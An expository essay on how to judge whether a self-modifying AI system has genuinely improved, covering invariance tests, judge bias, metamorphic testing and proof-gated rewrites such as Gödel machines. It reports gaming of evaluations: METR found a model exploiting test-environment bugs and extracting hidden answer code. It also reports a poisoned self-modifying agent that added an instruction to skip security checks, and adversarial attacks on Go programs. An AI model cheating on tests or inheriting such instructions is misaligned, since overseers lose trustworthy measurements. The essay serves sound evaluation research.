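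It is hard to know how common this is. By generation 1,000, about half of 142 yeast populations with the same founder had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10% had lost immunity too. But Buskirk and colleagues traced the full cycle in only one line of descent, and they knew of no other confirmed case. They think the best-known earlier report, by Paquin and Adams, compared lineages living side by side rather than descendants with ancestors. Among strains in general, *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports departures from transitivity of around 20% in either direction for several combinations. But in Lenski's experiment, hundreds of contests among 21 samples from one population showed no significant departure. An evaluator who wants to add up gains along a chain of versions should therefore test a few distant pairs directly.

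### Opponents from outside

Go programs are a clear example of systems with a weakness that comparisons with their earlier versions did not expose. KataGo learned Go largely by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Games among its versions can show which is stronger, but if they all share a weakness that none can exploit, it will not affect their ratings.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but they could lead KataGo into serious blunders. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack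 still had the weakness.

KataGo's progress was still real for anyone who wants a strong opponent in ordinary games, but the attack shows that the claim of progress doesn't hold against every opponent. Someone relying on KataGo to withstand a hostile player would have been badly wrong.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs. They trained programs on hand-constructed positions, trained them through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changed the design of the neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

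An evaluator who tests both versions against outside attackers should train a new attacker against each version, with the same amount of training for both. Suppose an attacker trained only against the incumbent wins 95% of its games against the incumbent and 5% against the candidate. The candidate may have fixed the weakness, or the attacker may do worse because it never trained against the candidate. If new attackers with equal training win 95% of their games against the incumbent and 90% against the candidate, the repair has achieved very little.

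### Did it help, did it last, and is it better at improving?

Pu and colleagues separate three claims that people often make on the strength of one before-and-after score. Each needs its own comparison.

To judge whether a particular change helped, the evaluator compares the system before and after the change, keeping everything else the same. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work and adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. If the agent solves more new problems with the instruction than without it, the change helped.

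To find out whether the gain lasts, the evaluator has to test later versions. A later version may inherit the instruction but not follow it, or a newer instruction may interfere with it. Pu and colleagues cite work showing that agents can write useful instructions for themselves but gain little because they fail to retrieve or follow them. An agent that keeps adding skills can also become worse at finding the right one. The evaluator can run the later version with and without the inherited change. If its score is the same either way, the original gain has gone, even if the later version scores well for other reasons.

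Harmful changes can last too. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated test problems led a self-modifying agent to add an instruction to skip a security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean problems.

A system that has become better at improving itself has a better mechanism, Koch's term for the part that revises the rules. A rising score is not enough to show this. Suppose the old mechanism takes a system from 50 points to 60 in ten rounds, and a new mechanism then takes it from 60 to 66 in ten more. The new one gained less, but perhaps only because the easy improvements had already been made. To find out, the evaluator makes two copies of the 60-point system and gives one to each mechanism for ten rounds. If the new mechanism reaches 66 again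 and the old one reaches 62, the new one is better at improving this system. It is worse if the old one reaches 67.

Pu and colleagues recommend this design and add that neither mechanism should change during the test, because the evaluator would then no longer be comparing the two that were chosen. Few studies use the design. Pu and colleagues cite a review by Chen and colleagues, which found that only four of 26 studies claiming to improve an improvement procedure compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with matched budgets.

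### What to hold equal

Extra computing is the easiest advantage to overlook. If a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, five attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer raise its chance to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A candidate that makes five attempts will therefore look more than three times as good as an incumbent that makes one, even if each attempt is no better. Pu and colleagues report that the advantage of evolving agent programs over simple search can disappear when both get similar feedback and computing. They also cite a case where the system that was better with one attempt was not better with many, so it is worth comparing the two versions at several computing budgets.

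Both versions should have the same tools and permissions, unless a new tool is the change under test. If a coding agent rewrites its instructions in the same week its owner gives it a debugger, the evaluator should give the old version the debugger too.

The underlying model often changes along with the instructions and software around it. To separate their effects, the evaluator can test all four combinations, as with these invented scores:

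| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 40 | 42 |
| New model | 55 | 58 |

The latest system scores 18 points higher than the original. If the agent wrote the new instructions but a company supplied the new model, the agent's work accounts for only 2 or 3 of those points.

Both versions should start with the same memory, notes and saved files, because inherited memory can raise a score by itself. Lenski's laboratory deals with a similar problem in bacteria by giving both competitors a day to adjust to the growth medium. Sometimes the versions can't start alike, for example because the new one stores its memory in a form the old one can't read. In such cases, Pu and colleagues advise treating all the linked changes as one intervention. The evaluator can then tell whether the changes helped as a group, but not which of them made the difference.

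If the claim is about efficiency, the comparison should also include the resources used to find the improvement. Suppose the old and new mechanisms both use 100 hours of computing each time they improve a system, but finding the new one took 1,000 hours. If the new mechanism runs only once, it should be compared with the old mechanism given 1,100 hours. If it runs 50 times, the search adds 20 hours to each run, so the old mechanism should get 120 hours per run.

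## Checking that the gain does not depend on how it is described

Even when both versions face the same tasks in the same wording, that wording may happen to suit the candidate. To test for invariance, the evaluator makes a list of changes that should make no difference, applies each of them to both versions, and sees whether the same version stays ahead. If $G$ is the list and $S_T(v)$ is the score of version $v$ after change $T$, the candidate's lead is invariant under $G$ when

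$$S_T(c) > S_T(i) \quad \text{for every } T \in G$$

Both systems may score lower when the tasks are reworded, as long as the candidate still ranks above the original. Suppose the candidate leads 80 to 70 on the tasks as first worded. If the scores on the reworded tasks are 65 and 60, the lead has survived. If they are 65 and 68, it has not, unless the difference is small enough to be chance.

### Objectivity as invariance

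The idea comes from physics. The laws of Newtonian mechanics stay the same if you move an experiment to another place, run it later, rotate it, reflect it in a mirror or put it on a train moving at a steady speed. Roberts (2013) quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner as saying that if certain events always bring about another, then the transformed events always bring about the transformed one.

Many ordinary comparisons fail the test. Suppose two cars travel in the same direction at 50 and 70 km/h. Seen from a train moving beside them at 70 km/h, the first car moves backwards at 20 km/h and the second stands still, so the car that was slower is now faster. The difference between their velocities is 20 km/h from both the road and the train. A physicist would count that difference as a fact about the cars alone, but not their ranking by speed.

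The philosopher Robert Nozick built an account of objectivity on this idea in his book *Invariances* (2001). He held that an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. The shape of a bottle is objective because it stays the same when someone turns or moves the bottle. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) quotes Nozick alongside an earlier statement by the mathematician Hermann Weyl: "Objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". An automorphism is a rearrangement that preserves a thing's structure.

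Someone still has to decide which transformations are admissible, and they can admit too many. Suppes (2000), in *Invariance Symmetry and Meaning*, cites a classical result that only logical relations are invariant under every one-to-one mapping of the objects in a model. If any person may be swapped for any other, "Ann is taller than Ben" can become false, while "Ann is Ann" stays true. If too few transformations are admitted, something that depends on the description will pass as objective. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, consider the related worry that invariance only reveals conventions people had already adopted. They conclude that physics depends on convention but can still represent the world objectively.

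### Miller's weather

The philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s that a natural measure of improvement can fail this test badly. Karl Popper had wanted to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, which matters if science moves from one false theory to the next. Pavel Tichý proposed measuring this closeness, roughly, by counting a theory's errors.

Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A says that it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one error. Theory B says that it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Now define two new words. The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so hot rainy weather and cold dry weather both qualify. It is *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The same three descriptions can now be rewritten:

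| | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Both theories are false in both vocabularies, so translation doesn't change whether they are true, but it does change how many errors they contain. Replacing B with A is progress if errors are counted in the first vocabulary and a step backwards if they are counted in the second.

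The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the old words can be built from the new ones in the same way that the new ones are built from the old. Weather is rainy if it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither, and windy if it is both hot and Arizonan or neither. Logic therefore gives no reason to start from one set and call the other artificial.

One could reply that hot, rainy and windy are natural properties, which "carve reality at the joints", while Minnesotan and Arizonan are not, but we would then need to know which properties are natural before we could estimate progress. Suppose you learn only that it is raining, and want to compare A with the theory that it is cold, dry and windy. If the ordinary vocabulary is the right one, A must have one error fewer, because the two theories differ only about rain. In the other vocabulary, A can have more errors than its rival. If the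 weather is hot, rainy and windy, for example, A has three errors and its rival has two. There may be evidence about which properties are natural, such as whether they take part in causal relations, but we would have to answer a large scientific question before we could count errors.

Tichý denied that statements in the two vocabularies mean the same thing. In the first vocabulary, A differs from the truth in one respect, so the two are neighbours in the space of possibilities, while in the second they are at opposite corners. If possibilities are partly defined by which others they are next to, the translation doesn't preserve them, and there is no contradiction. But then two groups of researchers could study the same weather in different vocabularies and have no common measure of who is closer to the truth. Physicists can also formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the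 basic quantities or with mass and momentum, and on this view the two formulations are no longer obviously the same theory.

Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends Tichý by arguing that nobody could meet Miller's demand. If one person measures a distance in metres and another in yards, we convert to one unit before comparing their guesses, and we don't expect the numbers to match. This is sensible advice, but the analogy seems to miss the troubling part of Miller's example, which is that his translation reverses the order. Changing units preserves the order. Guesses that are off by 1 and 3 metres are off by about 1.1 and 3.3 yards, so the better guess stays better.

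The difficulty is smaller for an evaluator with a definite purpose. If a grower's crop fails in hot dry weather and in cold wet weather, "Minnesotan" is the property that matters to her, and B is right about it while A is wrong. Her purpose belongs in the criterion $K$, which should state what counts as one error. Checklists should state this too. If the incumbent fails only on speed and the candidate only on documentation, they are level, but splitting "speed" into three items puts the candidate ahead by two.

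### Reordering, rewording and rescaling

The simplest change is to swap the order in which a judge sees two answers, as Stroganov did in his blind audit of self-written prompts. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the judge's preference for the candidate from its preference for a position. Score the verdict from +2, if the judge finds the first answer much better, to −2, if it finds the second much better. If $q$ is the preference for the candidate and $b$ the preference for whatever comes first, then

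$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b, \qquad q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

where $v_1$ is the verdict with the candidate first and $v_2$ the verdict with the candidate second. Suppose the judge gives +2 and then +1. The preference for the candidate is only 0.5, and the preference for first place is 1.5. With only the first verdict, the evaluator would have thought the candidate much better. The formula assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal, and it is less accurate near the ends of the scale, where the judge can't express a stronger view.

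How much the order of the answers matters depends on the judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both heavily biased even though their verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. Repeating a test in the same order is therefore no substitute for swapping the answers, since a judge that always picks the first one will give the same verdict each time.

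Swapping helps to find unreliable verdicts, but a verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' first verdicts matched the reference answers on 47–51% of the pairs where the swap changed the choice, and on only 60–69% of the pairs where it didn't.

Rewording the tasks can change scores a lot. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to rewrite test problems and another to discard any rewrite that changed the answer, which left about 20 rewrites per problem. One problem describes four books and gives enough information to work out their total thickness, 188 mm. Phi-4 solved the original problem and a version addressed to an artist. When the problem was rewritten as a string of questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information.

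On a set of 500 school mathematics problems, Phi-4 got 93.4% right as printed, 38.2% right in every wording and 99.2% right in at least one. The 38.2% is compatible with high accuracy on each wording, since a model that solved each wording 95% of the time, independently, would solve all 21 wordings on only 34% of problems. Granite-3.3-8B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 86.2% to 82.6% as printed, but lost by 15.2% to 18.8% when a problem counted only if the model solved every wording. Both gaps are 3.6 points, small enough that chance may explain either. Thakur and colleagues used language models to check the rewrites and mark the answers. When those models were replaced, the average share of problems on which a correct answer turned wrong fell by up to 11.9 points, though the order of the tested models from most to least fragile hardly changed.

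Rewording a test often changes models' scores more than their rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording lowered accuracy but left the order of the models largely intact. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how novel a model's description of an alien creature is, checks rankings and scores separately. In most comparisons between wordings, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict. But one model averaged 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five other wordings. Each model gave only ten answers per new wording, so some of that spread may be noise. It would still be risky to compare an incumbent's score from one wording with a candidate's from another.

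The evaluator can also reword the judge's instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one judge ranked four models under five versions of its prompt. The ranking never changed when it judged conversations, but models changed places in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts when it judged whether factual answers were correct, even though that task has more objective answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that cosmetically reordering the judge's scoring guide changed the top-ranked answer on 15–41% of prompts. Replacing the judge is a stronger test, provided the new judge doesn't share the old one's errors.

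An evaluator can rename the variables in a program. The program does the same thing whether a variable is called `total` or `x7`, so a coding agent that finds a bug only when the name is `total` is relying on the names. This may not be a fault, because programmers choose names to be informative, and a candidate that uses them better is more useful on ordinary code.

Changing a score's units from seconds to milliseconds doesn't affect which system looks better, but dividing by a baseline can. Suppose the incumbent takes 10 seconds on one task and 90 on another, while the candidate takes 40 on each. The candidate is faster on average, at 40 seconds to the incumbent's 50. Dividing each time by the incumbent's time on the same task gives the candidate scores of 4 and 0.44, an average of 2.22, so it looks more than twice as slow. Dividing by the candidate's times instead gives the incumbent an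 average of 1.25, so the candidate looks faster. If the tasks come up equally often and total waiting time is what matters, the average in seconds is the right one.

Correcting a score for chance agreement can also change who is ahead. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. Suppose people rate 90 of 100 answers good and 10 bad. A judge that calls every answer good agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Another judge catches eight of the bad answers and wrongly rejects ten good ones. It agrees only 88% of the time, but its kappa is 0.51. On one of the benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement with people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa.

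### Testing a program when nobody knows the answer

Invariance can also expose errors when nobody has a list of correct answers. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network. But if every road is two-way, the shortest route from X to Y must be as long as the shortest route from Y to X. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

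Suppose the road between towns A and C is 20 km long, the road between B and C is 10 km, and the road between A and B is 30 km. A faulty program for finding shortest distances visits the nearest unvisited town first and records the distance through it, even if it has already found a shorter route. Starting from C, it first records the direct distance to A as 20 km. It then visits B, finds a route to A of 10 + 30 = 40 km, and replaces the 20 with 40. Starting from A, it visits C first and returns 20 km. The distance should be the same in both directions, so the disagreement reveals the bug. Such a disagreement would be just as easy to see with a million towns, even though the right answer would no longer be obvious.

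*Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) describes the general procedure. The tester runs the program on some inputs, changes the inputs according to a known relation, runs it again, and checks that the outputs relate as expected. Testers typically use five to nine relations and can apply the same ones to every new version of a program. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that people choose the relations by hand, which requires a deep understanding of the program and its subject.

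Compilers suit this method well. A tester can run a program, note which lines never execute on a given input, delete some of them, and compile the program again. The new version should give the same output on that input. According to *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025), methods of this kind have found more than 1,000 bugs in widely used compilation tools, including GCC. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) reports five more in GCC and LLVM, found by rewriting loops in equivalent ways.

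### When the test measures something else

Psychologists worry about a different way for a comparison to fail. A questionnaire might measure one thing in one group of people and something else in another, in which case comparing their scores is meaningless. They call the property that rules this out *measurement invariance*. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the definition by William Meredith:

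$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the set of answers, $\xi$ is the underlying trait and $g$ is the group. Among people with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers must be the same in every group. For a self-modified system, the groups are the incumbent and the candidate.

In the standard model, each answer equals an intercept, plus a loading times the trait, plus noise. Suppose an item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 1, so someone with a trait level of 4 scores 6 on average. If the intercept rises to 3, the same person scores 7 on average without having changed. Researchers who test people twice look for such shifts in stages, as in *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury*. They first check that the same items go together on both dates, then that the loadings match, and then that people use the response options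 in the same way. They can attribute a change in the average score to the trait only if all three hold.

People's answers do shift in this way after major events. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates their back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After having renal colic, which is far more painful than anything they had known, they rate the same back pain 3. People can also change how much they value different parts of their lives, or what they take a word such as "health" to include. Measured shifts can be small. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* found two in a health questionnaire given before and after heart treatment, both smaller than 0.15 standard deviations.

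Vanier and colleagues describe a partial remedy from a study of the 1970s. A course meant to make people less dogmatic had apparently made them rate themselves as more dogmatic, although they said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that the participants had become stricter judges of dogmatism, and proposed asking people afterwards to rate their earlier selves again. This relies on memory, but with a computer system the evaluator can keep the incumbent's actual answers and have the candidate rate those. If the incumbent rated its own answers 6 out of 10 and the candidate rates its own 8, the answers may have improved. If the candidate also rates the old answers 8, only the rating has gone up.

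Questionnaires written for people do badly on this test when language models answer them. A good questionnaire includes pairs of opposed items, and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between such items of −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, which tend to agree with both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) adds that the usual measure of internal consistency can look acceptable even when the answers are structured quite differently from people's. Models also differ from each other. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), between 16 and 22 of the 44 items on a personality questionnaire had different loadings when two models answered as simulated people.

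Some researchers think strict measurement invariance is too much to ask. *GYROval* reports that Christian Welzel rejects it as a requirement for comparing values across cultures, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. An index that Welzel created lacks invariance across countries. It seems reasonable to tolerate a small shift when the difference in scores is large, but the evaluator has to measure the shift to know that it is small.

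### Three time horizons for one model

Performance tests can also become meaningless, for example if the incumbent solves the tasks and the candidate finds a way round them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found this problem in June when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested in its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer.

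METR's result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten hard tasks. Without cheating, it solves two and fails two, and it cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

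The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

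The three rules measure different things, so their results may not agree. Someone who needs work done without cheating should count cheating as failure. But that may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the rate of cheating can depend on the exact wording of the instructions, so rewording the tasks might change every figure that depends on that rate.

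### Invariant and still wrong

A program that always gives the same output passes many invariance tests. For example, a route program that returns 0 km for every pair of towns gives the same length in both directions. Chen and colleagues suggest a second check, that the distances from town X to a town on the route and from there to town Y should add up to the distance from X to Y. The program passes this too, because 0 + 0 = 0. A program that returns exactly twice the true distance also passes both checks. To catch these errors, the evaluator needs at least one measured distance.

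An undeserved advantage can survive every change the evaluator thinks of. If a judge prefers long answers and the candidate writes longer ones, the candidate will win whichever answer is shown first, and probably with reworded questions too. A preference for length has to be tested for directly, as Norman and colleagues did with their 21 judges, finding almost none.

A gain can be real even if it fails an invariance test. Merge sort, for example, has a real advantage on reversed lists, even though it loses on lists already in order. When a ranking changes like this, the evaluator should narrow the range $D$ in the claim or work out how often each condition arises.

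Choosing which changes belong on the list requires a judgment about what matters. For example, shuffling the input doesn't affect the output of the sorting program that drops repeated numbers, since 3, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 3 both become 1, 3. The program would fail if a tester added the relation that inserting a second 3 into the input must make the output one number longer. But this relation assumes that the program should keep repeated numbers. The person who commissioned the program should decide whether that is true before anyone has seen which version each test would favour.

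## Proving that a change is an improvement before adopting it

A proof can cover every input, whereas invariance tests, like all tests, cover only the inputs that someone runs. The evaluator can also have the proof before the candidate has done any work.

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each either is an axiom, accepted at the outset, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check the list line by line without understanding why the proof works. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Similarly, it takes some effort to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone told that it equals 83 × 97 can confirm this with one multiplication.

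A proof can serve as an external standard even if the self-modified system wrote it. If the theorem is false and the axioms are true, any supposed proof must break a rule, and a correct checker will reject it. The evaluator must control the checker and the theorem, but not the search for the proof.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that a system can change how it searches for programs without changing how it checks them. The programs combine eight true-or-false inputs using seven operations, each of which can be AND, OR or exclusive OR. The checker compares a program's output with the required output on all 256 combinations of inputs, which amounts to a proof for programs this small. One search procedure tried candidates in a fixed order and called the checker 1,094 times on average before it found a correct program. Another needed about 10 calls because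 it stored the input on which each rejected candidate had failed and skipped any later candidate that would fail on it too. Both could find a correct program for all 2,187 targets. The checker accepted the same programs whichever search was used, so a system can freely rewrite its search procedure as long as the checker stays the same.

### Replacing a sorting routine under proof

Suppose a program is about to replace insertion sort with merge sort. First, someone other than the program writes the specification and locks it. The specification requires, as before, that the output be in ascending order and contain every number exactly as often as the input did.

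The next step is a theorem relating the candidate, merge sort, to the incumbent, insertion sort. The first part could be that both routines return the same output for every list. The second could be that merge sort's worst case takes no more comparisons than insertion sort's at any list length, and fewer for lists of four or more numbers.

To prove the first part, we need only show that both routines meet the specification. Two ascending lists that contain the same numbers equally often must be identical, since both begin with the smallest number, continue with the next smallest, and so on. For merge sort, the proof is by induction on the length of the list. A list of one number or none is already in order. For a longer list, we assume that the routine sorts every shorter list correctly, so both halves come back in order. The merging step repeatedly takes the smaller of the two numbers at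 the front of the halves, so every number it takes later is at least as large. It also moves each number exactly once. A similar induction works for insertion sort.

The second part needs a bound on the number of steps. Each comparison in a merge puts one number in place, and the last number needs no comparison, so merging $n$ numbers takes at most $n-1$. If $M(n)$ is the most comparisons that merge sort can need, then

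$$M(n) \le M(\lfloor n/2 \rfloor) + M(\lceil n/2 \rceil) + n - 1, \qquad M(1) = 0$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and up. It follows that $M(n) \le n\lceil \log_2 n\rceil - 2^{\lceil \log_2 n\rceil} + 1$, which gives the earlier figure of 8,977 for 1,000 numbers. For insertion sort, one bad input is enough. A reversed list takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 6 for four numbers, while merge sort never needs more than 5.

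The program, or anyone else, writes all this out in formal steps. The checker checks each step and confirms that the last line is the agreed theorem about the exact code the program will install. The gate switches routines only after the proof passes.

### Equivalent, no worse, better

The sorting theorem combines claims of different strength. The candidate is *equivalent* to the incumbent if both give the same output on every input. It is *no worse* if it scores at least as high on the criterion, and *better* if it scores higher.

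Equivalence is usually the easiest of these to prove. It depends only on the two programs and the meaning of the programming language, so nobody has to predict which inputs will come up. The specification still has to be precise. Two routines that sort people by surname can both meet the specification without being equivalent, because they may put two people called Lee in different orders. Equivalence also doesn't make a change worthwhile, since a slower routine can give the same outputs.

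Whether a change can be proved "no worse" depends on what the claim covers. Merge sort is provably no worse than insertion sort in the worst case, but not on every list, since insertion sort needs fewer comparisons when the numbers are already in order. Proving that a change is "better on average" requires an assumption about how often each kind of list arises. A proof can confirm the earlier threshold of about one reversed list in 127, but someone has to check the actual lists to find out how many are reversed. Proving a claim about seconds rather than comparisons would also require a detailed model of the processor. It is often more practical to prove that the old and new versions give the same results, and to measure their speed.

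### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine applies this procedure to an entire program, including the part that looks for proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that runs a problem solver and a proof searcher side by side. The problem solver acts on the outside world and collects rewards, perhaps badly at first. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite that would provably raise the machine's utility, which is typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

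$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The distribution $\mu$ describes how the surroundings behave. The machine's information about $\mu$ may be only that $\mu$ belongs to some set of possible distributions.

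The initial program contains six kinds of axioms:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine. For example, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms state which inputs count as reward and what each computation costs.
- Environment axioms restrict how the surroundings can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, along with rules for handling strings of bits.
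- Initial state axioms describe what the memory held at the start, including the program itself. This is not circular, since a program can print its own text.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

The searcher runs small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, to write the proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule to two earlier lines, so it cannot insert a line that doesn't follow. Each technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, which is smaller for longer programs. In round $i$, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round 3, two in round 4 and 128 in round 10.

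The search succeeds when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a bit of memory. If it is 1 at time $t_1$, the machine runs the proposed rewrite, and if it is 0, it keeps running the old program. The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

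The right-hand side includes the value of waiting, because the old program would keep searching and might find something better. Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 10 units of reward a day. Rewrite A would earn 12 a day but delete the proof searcher. If the old program would find rewrite B after 10 days, and B earns 15 a day, switching to A now yields 1,200 units, while waiting yields 10 × 10 + 90 × 15 = 1,450. The target theorem is therefore false for A, even though A earns more per day than the current program. If B would take 70 days to find, waiting yields only 1,150 and the theorem is true. It is also true if A keeps the searcher and still finds B after 10 days, since switching to A then yields 1,470.

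Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal. He means that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, adopting the rewrite has a higher expected utility than waiting for its current proof searcher to find an alternative. A better program may still exist that the searcher would never have found. The comparison also accounts for the changes the new version will later make to itself, though Löb's theorem limits how far a system can prove its own proofs reliable.

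Counting the value of waiting makes the theorem strong but hard to prove, because to justify rewrite A, the machine has to establish something about every discovery it might make later. The easiest rewrites to justify are those that only make the existing system faster. Schmidhuber points out that the machine doesn't need exact utilities for this. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to install, it may be easy to prove that switching is worthwhile. He also offers a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine adopts any rewrite that provably does no harm.

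### Why no general-purpose version has been practical

One obstacle is the time needed to find a proof. Suppose proof techniques are programs written with ten possible instructions, and the shortest technique that works is 30 instructions long. If all programs of the same length are equally probable, this one has a probability of $10^{-30}$, and the searcher may take around $10^{30}$ steps before running it. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than 30 trillion years. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal only in a sense that ignores such constant factors. The machine could replace it with a faster one, but only after the original searcher has found the first proof. Schmidhuber leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems to supply as axioms at the start so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch.

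The environment axioms are another obstacle. They are easy to write for a closed setting such as sorting, but it is hard to see what axioms could be true of an office or a street and also strong enough to prove which of two programs will earn more reward there. Schmidhuber replies to critics that probability theory can express uncertainty. He is right, but someone still has to supply probabilities that fit the world.

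Most later designs do not require a proof. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) observe that higher utility is difficult to prove for learning systems, whose performance is known only from noisy measurements. Their framework instead accepts a change on statistical evidence. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of self-modified coding agents and evaluates them on benchmarks, without proving that they have improved.

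### Milawa, a prover that replaced its own checker

Proving changes before adopting them has worked for self-modification in a narrower field. Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and then checks them. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa replaces its own proof checker with stronger ones. Milawa starts from a core, or kernel, of 1,700 lines in the programming language Lisp. The first 800 lines define a simple checker that accepts only the most basic proof steps.

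Proofs in such small steps are long. To turn "A or B" into "B or A", the first checker requires three lines:

1. A or B (given).
2. Not-A or A (a rule allows this for any statement A).
3. B or A (by the "cut" rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C", with A in the place of C).

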